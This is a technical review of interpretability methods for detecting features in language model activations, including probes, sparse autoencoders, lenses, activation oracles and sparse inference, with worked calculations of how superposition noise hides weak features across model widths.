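# Evaluating feature-detection interpretability methods across language model sizes and families

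## Features, superposition and the methods that look for them

Feature-detection methods examine the numbers inside a language model to work out which concepts the model represents as it processes a text. These concepts can range from "this passage is in French" to "this conversation is a safety test". Researchers use the methods to audit models before release and to find concepts that a model represents but that never appear in its output. They have applied the methods to models with as few as 70 million parameters (the numbers set during training) and to commercial systems such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

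It is hard to judge which method works best. Researchers often first test a new method on a larger model than they used for its predecessor, so a higher score may be partly due to the model. There is also seldom a ground truth for faint concepts, which share their vector with many stronger ones.

### Activations and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. At the bottom of the stack, this vector encodes little more than the token's identity. At the top, the model multiplies it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and predicts the next token from those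 scores. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that nobody can reliably read the intermediate activations the way one reads a sentence.

The obvious approach is to examine one coordinate at a time. In some layers the coordinates are the outputs of individual neurons, and a few neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but most don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

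So interpretability researchers mostly look for directions, which may run diagonally across many coordinates. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the activations represent, and the usual assumption gives each feature a direction of its own. An activation $x$ is then a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is how strongly that feature is active at this token, and $b$ is a fixed offset. For any token, nearly all the $c_i$ are zero, because any given feature, such as French text or a mention of a dog, is absent from most passages. The familiar evidence for this picture comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

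The theory of features and superposition is still tentative. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered three working definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing to any. The one they had in mind while writing was roughly a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. Some concepts may not be single directions. Days of the week and months of the year, for example, seem to lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, though researchers dispute this interpretation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, acknowledges that features and superposition are a useful theory that nobody has tested very much.

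### Superposition in two dimensions

A space with $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more than $m$ features must therefore use overlapping directions for some of them, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks by training a network to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was usually absent, it represented additional features in overlapping directions, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other.

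The smallest useful example of superposition has three features, A, B and C, whose directions lie in a plane 120° apart, so the dot product of any two directions is −½. One reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero (ReLU). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this arrangement in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to show both how well superposition can work and how it fails.

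If only A is active, at strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the readout is perfect. If all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

If A is active at 1 and B at 0.4, the dot products are 0.8 for A, −0.1 for B and −0.7 for C. After ReLU, the reading for A is slightly too low and the reading for B is zero. A slower procedure that searched for the fewest features adding up to the activation would recover both values exactly. Whether a feature can be found therefore depends on the readout as well as the model, and Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score from a linear readout doesn't establish that a feature is absent.

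### What "weakly represented" can mean

The phrase covers three conditions that call for different remedies.

A feature can be important even if it is small in magnitude, meaning that its $c_i$ at the token in question is low compared with everything else in the vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, splits the vector for a concept into a part built from directions linked to individual words and a remainder. The word-linked part carried a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The researchers rescaled both parts to the same size and used each to replace one concept, such as a sport that Claude had silently picked, with another. The replacement reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials with the word-linked part and 5% with the remainder. This shows which directions drive a verbal report, but not how much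 a small component does at its natural strength.

A rare feature has $c_i = 0$ on almost all text but may be large when it is active. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues set how often a feature is zero separately from how heavily errors on it are weighted, and its strength when active was separate from both. Rarity mainly hurts methods that must learn a feature from a sample of text. If a method averages its errors over billions of activations, ignoring a feature that occurs in only a handful of them barely raises the average. Once researchers know its direction, a rare feature may be easy to detect.

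Masking, which is what happened to B, occurs when other active features hide a feature of moderate strength, so the same feature can be easy to detect in one sentence and hidden in the next. The detection method can also cause masking. A learned unit for a general property sometimes fails to activate on inputs that a more specific unit already covers, a failure known as absorption.

A concept that the model leaves unsaid is a different case. In one of the July 2026 experiments, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but "orange" was the top-ranked word internally across a range of layers, so the unstated concept was far from faint by this measure.

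The distinction matters because many tests of interpretability methods check whether a method can recover information that a model withholds. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, test their method on models that an earlier team had fine-tuned to play the word game Taboo, in which each model gives hints towards a secret word but never says it. Recovering the word from activations shows that the method can find something the model doesn't say, but it is evidence about weak features only if someone has also measured how strongly the activations carry the word.

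### The main families of methods

A linear probe maps an activation to one number for one named concept. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept, labels them, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $a$ so that $w \cdot x + a$ is high when the concept is present. Because probes need labels, they can't discover a concept that nobody thought to name. A probe can also succeed on information that the trained model never uses, since even randomly initialised networks make many properties of their input linearly readable.

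Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions by compressing activations into a few active units and rebuilding them. In the original form that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + b_e)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = W_d z + b.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for activity:

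$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its value estimates some $c_i$, and the matching column of $W_d$ estimates the direction $d_i$. The second term of the loss pushes most latents to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so. Without this term, the SAE could reconstruct activations well from directions that have no particular meaning. Later designs change the sparsity rule but keep the same overall approach.

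An SAE turns an activation into a list of active latents with their strengths, but the latents are unlabeled. The researcher chooses the number of latents, so it doesn't measure how many features the model has. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on activations from the same 512-neuron layer. Shi and colleagues report that one dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million ever became active. They also repeat a caution from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

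Vocabulary lenses turn an activation into a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens applies the model's unembedding matrix early, skipping the remaining layers. This works tolerably in late layers and badly in earlier ones. The tuned lens fits a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's eventual output. The Jacobian lens, which produced the citrus result, uses a thousand prompts to estimate how a small change in an activation would, on average, shift the model's output at that position or later. None of the three needs human labels, but none can list a concept that has no single-token name. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the tuned lens also tends to show the final answer when the intermediate step is what matters. Model size matters too, because the trained correction for such a lens grows with the square of the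 model's width, as Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. They offer a compressed version with up to 98.4% fewer trainable parameters.

Activation readers are language models that accept an activation in place of a word. Activation oracles, the kind that Karvonen and colleagues train, also take a question ("Is this a positive sentiment?") and answer it in words. Their training combines plain text prediction with questions whose answers are known, so it needs some labels. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which takes no question, one language model describes the activation and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the pair on reconstruction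 error after a warm start on text summaries, without any labels for what an activation contains. Free text can express far more than a list of tokens or latents, but it also makes it hard to know where an answer came from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of "text inversion", in which an activation reader may reconstruct the passage around the activation and answer from that, as anyone with the passage could.

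Text searches instead start with a direction, such as an SAE latent or the weights of a probe, and find text that strongly activates it. The simple version ranks passages in a large corpus by how strongly they activate the direction. Bricken and colleagues published top-ranking examples for every latent in 90 dictionaries. A researcher can also construct new text to activate the direction. The search needs no labels, but a person or a language model must then work out what the passages have in common. If nothing in the corpus strongly activates the direction, what the passages share will be misleading.

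### Detecting a feature and explaining it

Detecting a feature means telling when it is present, while explaining it means describing it in words. A method can succeed at one and fail at the other. An SAE latent can pick out the same kind of passage every time even though nobody has a good description of it, and a fluent description can be wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such descriptions are more often right about the theme than about the details, so whether a description counts as correct can depend on which of these the grader checks.

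Stronger claims about features need different kinds of evidence. Shi and colleagues rank these claims on six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder predicts the feature better with the activation than without it, and a good probe score is evidence near this level. At a higher level, intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the expected route. At the highest level, an account of the computation correctly predicts new cases.

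Detection, at least, has standard measures. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 passages, 20 of which really contain the feature (the counts are invented):

| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detector positive | 12 | 18 |
| Detector negative | 8 | 962 |

Precision is the share of positive calls that are correct, here 12 out of 30, or 40%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector catches, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Plain accuracy is 97.4%, which is lower than the 98% that a detector would get by never making a positive call.

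Most detectors give a score, and the researcher chooses the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly picked passage with the feature scores higher than a randomly picked passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Unlike AUROC, precision depends heavily on how rare the feature is. If 200 of the 1,000 passages had contained the feature, a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have had a precision of about 89%, with no change in AUROC. Two studies can therefore report very different precision for equally good detectors just because one used a more common feature.

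### What grows when the model grows

"Scale" can refer to at least five things in this research. The subject model, whose activations are being studied, can have more parameters, which usually means more layers and wider activations. The explainer, a language model that writes an explanation from activations or example texts, can be larger, and so can the judge, a language model that grades the explanation. A dictionary can have more latents, and any trained method can learn from more data.

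In practice, the size of the subject model, the size of the oracle and the task tend to change together. Karvonen and colleagues build each oracle from the subject model itself, so the oracle that reads Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has 70 billion parameters and the one that reads Qwen3-8B has 8 billion. They also ran the Taboo test on Gemma-2-9B-IT but a test of secretly encoded instructions on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so a difference between those two scores reflects the task and the model family as well as size.

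The NLA experiments show how hard it is to separate the possible causes of a difference between models after the fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on three Claude models, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and scored the descriptions on five tests of whether they recover information that the activation should contain. The Opus NLA did best on four of the five. The researchers used the same training text for all three NLAs and took every activation from two-thirds of the way up the model, which rules out differences in training text and relative depth as causes.

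The differences between the Opus and Haiku NLAs have several possible explanations. Opus may represent the relevant information more clearly. But both halves of each NLA start as copies of the subject model, with the second cut off at the layer under study, so the Opus NLA also had a different explainer, which may write better descriptions or make better guesses about the surrounding text. The training budgets and settings differed as well. Reconstruction results don't show which explanation is right, since the Opus NLA recovered a *smaller* share of the variance in its activations than the Haiku NLAs did. On the classification test, the Opus NLA already scored 83% early on and finished at 86%, so it reached most of that score before the reconstruction training had much effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ask readers to treat the three NLAs as "independent demonstrations rather than a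 controlled comparison across model scale".

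## What mathematics and synthetic data predict about weak features

If an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, one can calculate how weak a feature can get before a given readout misses it. The calculation also bears on the attribution problem, because it predicts that an unchanged method will find weaker features in a wider model, as long as the wider model doesn't also have more features active at once. Researchers have tested parts of this theory on synthetic activations that they built from known features.

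### Interference on a linear readout

Suppose a researcher knows the direction $d_j$ of one feature and has subtracted the offset $b$ from the activation. The simplest readout is the dot product of the activation with that direction:

$$d_j \cdot x = c_j + \sum_{i \neq j} c_i \,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The term $c_j$ is the strength the researcher wants. The sum is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes its strength times the overlap between its direction and $d_j$.

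Assume that the directions are independent random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, and that the way they lie has nothing to do with which features are active together. An overlap $d_i \cdot d_j$ is then one coordinate of a random unit vector. The $m$ squared coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so a squared overlap averages $1/m$. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, so the interference averages zero. Its variance is

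$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \neq j} c_i^2.$$

When dozens of features are active, the interference roughly follows a bell curve. Because the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the sum of squared strengths is close to the squared length of the activation. The interference therefore has a standard deviation of about $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{m}$, which a researcher can measure without knowing any of the features. Feature $j$ stands out from the interference by about $\sqrt{m}\, c_j / \lVert x \rVert$ standard deviations. If a feature accounts for a fixed share of the activation's length, quadrupling the width $m$ doubles this number.

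Training could spread feature directions out more evenly than random, but this would reduce their average squared overlap only slightly. The Welch bound, a theorem that *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) applies to SAE dictionaries, limits how small that average can be when features outnumber dimensions. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the smallest possible average is 0.00124, compared with 0.00130 for random directions. A network could still have less overlap than average where it matters, between features that often occur together, but it could also have more.

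### One readout, two widths

If 50 features are active at strength 1 in a model with 2,000 dimensions, the noise in detecting another feature has a variance of 50/2,000, or a standard deviation of 0.158. A feature at strength 0.4 is then 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. In a model with 8,000 dimensions and the same 50 active features, the standard deviation falls to 0.079, and the weak feature is 5.1 times as large.

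For a researcher testing for one concept, 2.5 standard deviations is already useful and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96. Searching through many candidates is much harder. If the researcher scores 16,000 candidate directions on one activation, about 90 inactive features will score above 0.4 by chance. The largest of $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution rarely exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations, which is 4.4 for 16,000 candidates. With the cut-off there, fewer than one activation in ten produces a false positive.

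| | 2,000 dimensions, 50 active | 8,000 dimensions, 50 active | 8,000 dimensions, 200 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| Margin of the weak feature (standard deviations) | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Chance that it clears a cut-off of 4.4 | 3% | 75% | 3% |

The chance in the second column is below 100% because noise can lower the weak feature's score as well as raise it.

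Suppose one team publishes a method and tests it on the narrow model, and a second team publishes the same readout under a new name and tests it on the wide model. Detection of the weak feature rises from 3% to 75%, entirely because the model is wider. But the third column shows that this advantage disappears if the wide model also has four times as many features active on each token.

The calculation applies fairly directly to SAEs, whose encoder also takes a dot product, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Elhage and colleagues point out that a negative bias lets a network discard small amounts of interference. The bias effectively sets a cut-off, so it also removes features too weak to exceed it.

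### Subtracting the interference

Interference, unlike ordinary noise, comes from other features in the same activation, so anyone who can identify those features can subtract them.

In the 2,000-dimensional example, each of the 50 strong features is 6.3 standard deviations above the noise, well past the cut-off. A researcher with the full list of directions could identify nearly all of them, estimate their strengths jointly and subtract the result. One or two might fall below the cut-off on the first pass, but they would be obvious in the remainder. A second pass would remove them and leave only the weak feature, about 45 standard deviations above the noise it creates in other directions. The narrow model's activation therefore did contain the weak feature, but a single dot product was too crude to detect it.

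Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when this kind of recovery works. It deals with signals that have many possible components but few active ones, and fewer measurements than components. Here the measurements are the $m$ coordinates of the activation, and the components are the strengths of $N$ features, of which at most $k$ are active. Because there are more unknowns than equations, infinitely many sets of strengths fit the activation perfectly, but under suitable conditions only one of them is sparse.

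Shi and colleagues quantify the gap between linear and ReLU readouts using two features that share one dimension. Placing the features on opposite sides of zero gives $x = c_1 - c_2$, where both strengths are positive. If the two are rarely active together, ReLU readouts recover both almost perfectly, because the sign of $x$ shows which one is active. A linear readout explains at most half the variance of each.

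With thousands of features, trying every sparse combination would take far too long. Practical methods instead look for the strengths that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dc \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |c_i|,$$

where the columns of the dictionary $D$ are the feature directions. A standard algorithm for this is FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm). It starts with every strength at zero and computes the part of the activation that the current strengths leave unexplained. It adjusts each strength according to how well its direction matches that remainder, then shrinks all the strengths slightly towards zero, so that the small ones become exactly zero. It repeats these steps, with some momentum to speed things up, typically 100 to 300 times for each activation. An SAE makes one pass.

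Recovery is possible only if no two sparse sets of strengths produce the same activation. The three directions at 120° in the previous section don't meet this condition when all three features can be active. Random directions meet it with high probability once $m$ exceeds a constant times $k \ln(N/k)$. If the dictionary is exact and the activation contains only the features in it, the guarantee doesn't depend on how strong each feature is, so it covers weak features too. In practice, the penalty $\lambda$ removes features whose strengths are much smaller than $\lambda$, and any part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't cover remains as noise.

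Requiring a *linear* readout to recover every combination of active features raises the necessary width to the order of $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(N/k)$. For a million features ($N$) with 100 active at once ($k$), *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts the necessary width at about 920 dimensions for sparse inference and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical transformer width of 4,096 is therefore enough for sparse inference but far too small for linear recovery.

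Both figures are rough because they set unknown constants to one. In the simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery began to work at about twice the value the basic formula gives, which would raise 920 to roughly 1,840. The linear figure also covers the worst possible combination of features. For a typical combination with random directions, the noise calculation above gives a much lower figure. A feature of strength 1 reaches the cut-off for a million candidates at about 2,800 dimensions, while a feature of strength 0.4 needs about 17,000. So linear readouts can work tolerably well at ordinary widths and still miss the weak features.

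### Probes, SAEs and sparse inference on known features

All of this assumes that the researcher has the right directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested what happens when a method has to learn them. They created between 50 and 10,000 synthetic features and, in most experiments, made ten active in each example, with strengths drawn evenly between 0 and 1. About 40% of active features were therefore weaker than 0.4. They then used a random matrix to compress the strengths into a smaller vector, which served as the activation.

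The classifier had to decide whether the first feature was stronger than 0.5. This feature appeared only with companions from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with companions from the second half in the hardest test, so a classifier that had learned to rely on the usual companions would fail. The researchers also computed a mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They paired each recovered feature with a true one, measured the correlation between their strengths across examples, and averaged the correlations over all pairs.

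With the true dictionary, FISTA had an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations (main results) and at least 0.83 on new ones (the paper's conclusion). Accuracy on new combinations was about 97% at every size, so the information was in the activations throughout.

DL-FISTA, a classical dictionary-learning method that alternates between inferring the features' strengths and updating their directions, reached 92% accuracy on new combinations with up to 500 features, against 83% for a linear probe. By 10,000 features, its MCC had fallen to about 0.3. SAEs did poorly even on small problems. With 100 features compressed into 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. Two SAE designs levelled off at 0.35–0.45, and a third design got worse as the data grew.

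Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary caused the SAEs' poor feature recovery by keeping each SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. For most SAEs this made little difference, with MCC staying around 0.15–0.4, compared with 0.75–0.95 for DL-FISTA. The SAEs had learned the wrong directions, so a better encoder could not recover the right features. On data with 5,000 features, ten of them active, one SAE activated about 120 latents per example, and fewer than 1% of those were correct.

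The Top-K SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of its largest latents, is an exception to the paper's conclusion that the dictionary is the bottleneck. At 100 features, its encoder caused much of the error. The directions it learned were good, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA reached an MCC of about 0.87 using its dictionary. But only about half the latents its own encoder activated were correct.

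The results at 10,000 features also may not reflect scale alone, because the researchers kept the training set at 5,000 examples as they added features. With ten active features per example, each feature would appear in about 500 examples when there were 100 features, but in only about five when there were 10,000. A method that can't learn a direction from five appearances is failing on rare features, and more data might fix that. The researchers tested larger training sets only with 100 features, where the extra data rescued DL-FISTA but not the SAEs.

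The linear probe's readout can look poor or good depending on the metric. At 10,000 features, its MCC across all features had dropped to 0.07, but it still separated strong from weak values of its one target feature with an AUROC of about 0.93. In the worked example, 2.5 standard deviations was likewise plenty for one named concept but far too little for a search.

On real language models the differences nearly vanish. The researchers trained classifiers on each method's output for eight text-sorting tasks, such as recognising a profession or a language:

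| Average accuracy | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| DL-FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |

DL-FISTA scores highest on both Pythia and Gemma, beating the probe by less than 0.2 points. Every method scores 2.4 to 3.4 points higher on Gemma than on Pythia, but the layer and dictionary size also differ. The tasks involve prominent concepts in familiar combinations, so they provide little evidence about weak features. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, which is very few for an SAE.

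### SynthSAEBench

The simulations above treat every feature as equally common and unrelated to the others, apart from the companions that the split withholds. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger generator with some of the structure they expect in language models. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active at a time on average.

To make an activation, the generator first selects which features fire. It draws a random number for each feature, with mild correlations between features, and the feature fires if its number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds make firing rates follow a long-tailed Zipfian distribution, as word frequencies do. The most common feature fires on 40% of activations and the rarest on about one in 2,000.

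The generator then arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". At most one of a parent's children can fire at once, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Apart from this, strengths vary around a mean that declines from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest. Finally, the generator multiplies each feature's strength by a nearly random direction and adds the results.

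The activations have an average length of 28, so the formula above gives noise of about $28/\sqrt{768}$, or 1.0. A typical feature therefore stands out by four to five standard deviations, around the cut-off of 4.4 for a search of this size. SynthSAEBench mostly tests features near the limit of what a plain dot product can detect among many others, and few of them are faint in the sense of the worked example.

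Because the true features are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can score an SAE in two ways. The first pairs SAE latents with true features so as to maximise their similarity, then averages the cosine similarity between the paired directions. This measure is called MCC, but it differs from the MCC of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, which compares strengths. The second is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which tests whether each latent fires when its best-matching feature does.

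None of the five SAE designs did this perfectly. The best, the Matryoshka SAE, reached a peak F1 of about 0.88. It trains nested subsets of its latents so that each subset must reconstruct the activation on its own. Logistic-regression probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features, averaged an F1 of 0.974 and an AUROC of 0.9999. The probes benefit from labels, and training can also tilt a probe away from common features that would interfere with it. Allowing SAEs more active latents raised their recall and lowered their precision, much as lowering a classification threshold does.

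Every feature in this benchmark is a direction by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that if SAEs fail here, the problem is with the SAEs rather than the theory that features are directions. That is fair for this benchmark, but their recommended SAE has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and training a network to reconstruct activations with too few latents encourages it to blend several features into one. They accept this shortage and aim for clean recovery despite it, since nobody can give an SAE one latent for every feature of a real model.

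Making each feature's strength more variable helped every SAE learn better directions but lowered its F1. The researchers' explanation is that occasional strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while occasional weak ones are hard to distinguish from superposition noise. An SAE can therefore learn the right direction for a feature and still miss the feature when it fires weakly.

The benchmark is much less informative about rare features. Its main results don't separate common features from rare ones, and both ground-truth measures average over latents, so a feature for which the SAE has no latent doesn't lower the score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses the same generator to audit SAE metrics. One of its controls, an ideal SAE that covers the first 4,096 features exactly and ignores the other 12,288, scores a perfect 1.0 on both measures. Even the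 rarest feature appears about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples, so the benchmark doesn't test features as rare as a concept that appears only a handful of times in a real corpus.

The matching-pursuit SAE complicates the case for sparse inference. It chooses latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones missed. This resembles the subtraction procedure described above, but the SAE also has to learn its directions. It reconstructed the activations better than any other design but scored poorly on both ground-truth measures. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased interference by narrowing the space, its reconstruction improved while its features got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations.

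This doesn't contradict the success of FISTA with a true dictionary. Matching pursuit never revises a strength once set, whereas FISTA keeps adjusting all of them together. More importantly, a flexible search gives training more ways to reach a low reconstruction error with wrong directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include DL-FISTA among their five designs, so we don't know whether it would do better on their correlated, hierarchical features.

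### Finding a feature from signs alone

A method can also detect a feature without measuring its strength. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) shows this in a small experiment with a method that requires no training. The method keeps only the sign of each coordinate in the activation and identifies a feature by its associated pattern of signs.

Most of their paper concerns real models, but they also tested sign matching on the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where the correct features are known. The networks compressed 20 to 200 features into 5 or 20 dimensions and represented 16 to 46 of them. Sign matching identified every represented feature in all but one network, where it found 15 of 17 (88%). Projecting onto each feature's own direction identified the same number in each network.

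The signs alone did not fully preserve feature strength. When the researchers kept each coordinate's sign, replaced its size with its average and passed the result through the network's own decoder, the reconstruction explained only 44–70% as much variance as the full activation did. The loss was greater in the 20-dimensional networks, even though their features overlapped much less.

Matching signs can fail to detect a weak feature when stronger features are also active. A feature active on its own has the same signs at strength 0.1 as at strength 1, so it is no harder to identify when faint. With stronger features present, the sign of each coordinate depends on them too. For random directions, matching signs keeps only $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the margin that a full dot product gives. In the worked example, the weak feature's margin would drop from 2.5 to 1.6 standard deviations in the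 narrow model, and from 5.1 to 3.2 in the wide one, where it would no longer clear the cut-off. Sign matching could therefore perform as well as projection in a toy network but clearly worse on faint features when many features are active.

### Where real activations may differ

Correlated features are the most immediate problem for the noise formula, which relies on positive and negative overlaps cancelling. In the 8,000-dimensional example, a typical overlap is about 0.011. If 50 features that tend to occur together all overlapped with the target in the same direction, their interference would add up to about 0.56, more than the weak feature's own 0.4. A probe could learn to correct for a regular group of features, but it could also learn to detect the group instead of the target, and then fail when the target occurs with different features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the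 correlations in their data, SAEs explained more of the variance but detected features slightly less well, which fits earlier findings that SAEs merge correlated features into one latent.

Trained networks' feature directions also don't have to be random. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks often put two features at exactly opposite ends of a line before forming more complicated arrangements. In a real model, Gemma 2 2B, Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE with different penalties on overlap between latents. Overlap was greatest with no penalty and fell steadily as the penalty rose, and they conclude that features don't become nearly perpendicular by themselves. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not suffer, so the extra overlap apparently wasn't essential for those problems. However, they compared penalised SAEs with unpenalised ones, not with random directions.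 Latents may also overlap because an SAE has split one feature into several similar pieces.

Curved features break the assumption of one direction per feature. If the days of the week lie evenly on a circle, a readout aimed at Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and a negative value for the rest. Tuesday then looks like a weak Monday, although the model may represent it just as strongly. Sparse inference can cover the circle with a separate direction for each day, but these directions aren't independent features, so counting them overstates the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave such geometry out of their generator and list it as future work.

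Linear and sparse readouts would both get worse if many features were active at once. The synthetic experiments set the number of active features, at ten in most of the tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues and at an average of 34 in SynthSAEBench. In a real model the number is unknown, and counting an SAE's active latents doesn't reveal it, because the researcher largely sets that count through the sparsity rule. Without an independent estimate of how the number of active features changes with model size, the formula can't show whether a larger model belongs in the second or third column of the table.

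## Comparing methods on one fixed model

Running every method on the same activations keeps the unknown number of active features from distorting a comparison. When the subject model, layer and texts are fixed, so are the width, the interference and the strength of each feature. Any difference in score must then come from the methods or from chance.

A method's score depends on its design, the labels and training data, how well the method is tuned and, for an SAE, how the latent to test is chosen. Random choices in training and evaluation also affect the score. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

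### How the SAE designs differ

Most fixed-model comparisons are between varieties of SAE. The original ReLU design penalizes the total strength of the active latents, weighted by $\lambda$, which makes it underestimate feature strengths even when there is no interference. Suppose one feature is active alone at strength $c$, and the SAE has learned the right unit direction for it. If the corresponding latent has activation $z$, the loss is $(c - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that value is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 gives an activation of 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.2 or less gives zero.

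Most later designs try to keep the latents sparse without this shrinkage:

| Design | What it changes | Effect on a weakly active feature |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Nothing (the original) | Reads low, or zero |
| Gated | One calculation decides whether a latent is active and another sets its strength; the sparsity charge applies only to the first | Keeps its strength if it passes the gate |
| JumpReLU | Sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it alone above; the charge is for the number of active latents | Vanishes below the threshold, reads in full above it |
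| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation, with no charge | Survives only if it ranks in the top $k$ |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the $k \times B$ largest latents across a batch of $B$ activations | Competes with latents across the whole batch |
| Matryoshka | Adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries | Depends on the activation function used with it |

In the earlier example, with 50 features at strength 1 and another at 0.4, a TopK SAE with $k = 50$ would usually drop the weak feature because the stronger ones fill all 50 places. JumpReLU thresholds can also exclude weak activations. Chanin reports thresholds from 2.59 to 16.76 in one of the public Gemma Scope SAEs, so no latent in that SAE can activate at a strength between zero and 2.59.

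The Matryoshka design is meant to reduce absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that activates on 95% of such words and misses an arbitrary 5%. In a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents, the smallest nested dictionary might be the first 2,048. These can't rely on later, more specific latents to handle exceptions, so training pushes them to cover general properties completely.

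### k-sparse probing

The most common way to test an SAE as a detector is k-sparse probing, which measures how much of a named concept the SAE has concentrated in a few latents. It works as follows:

1. Collect texts with and without the concept, run the subject model on them, and record its activations at one layer.
2. Pass the activations through the SAE's encoder to get the strength of every latent.
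3. For each latent, take its average strength on texts with the concept and subtract its average on texts without it.
4. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences, ignoring the sign.
5. Train a linear classifier on those $k$ numbers alone.
6. Score the classifier on texts it has not seen.

A high score at $k = 1$ means that a single latent tracks the concept, but at $k = 128$ the classifier can score well by combining many latents, even if none of them tracks the concept on its own.

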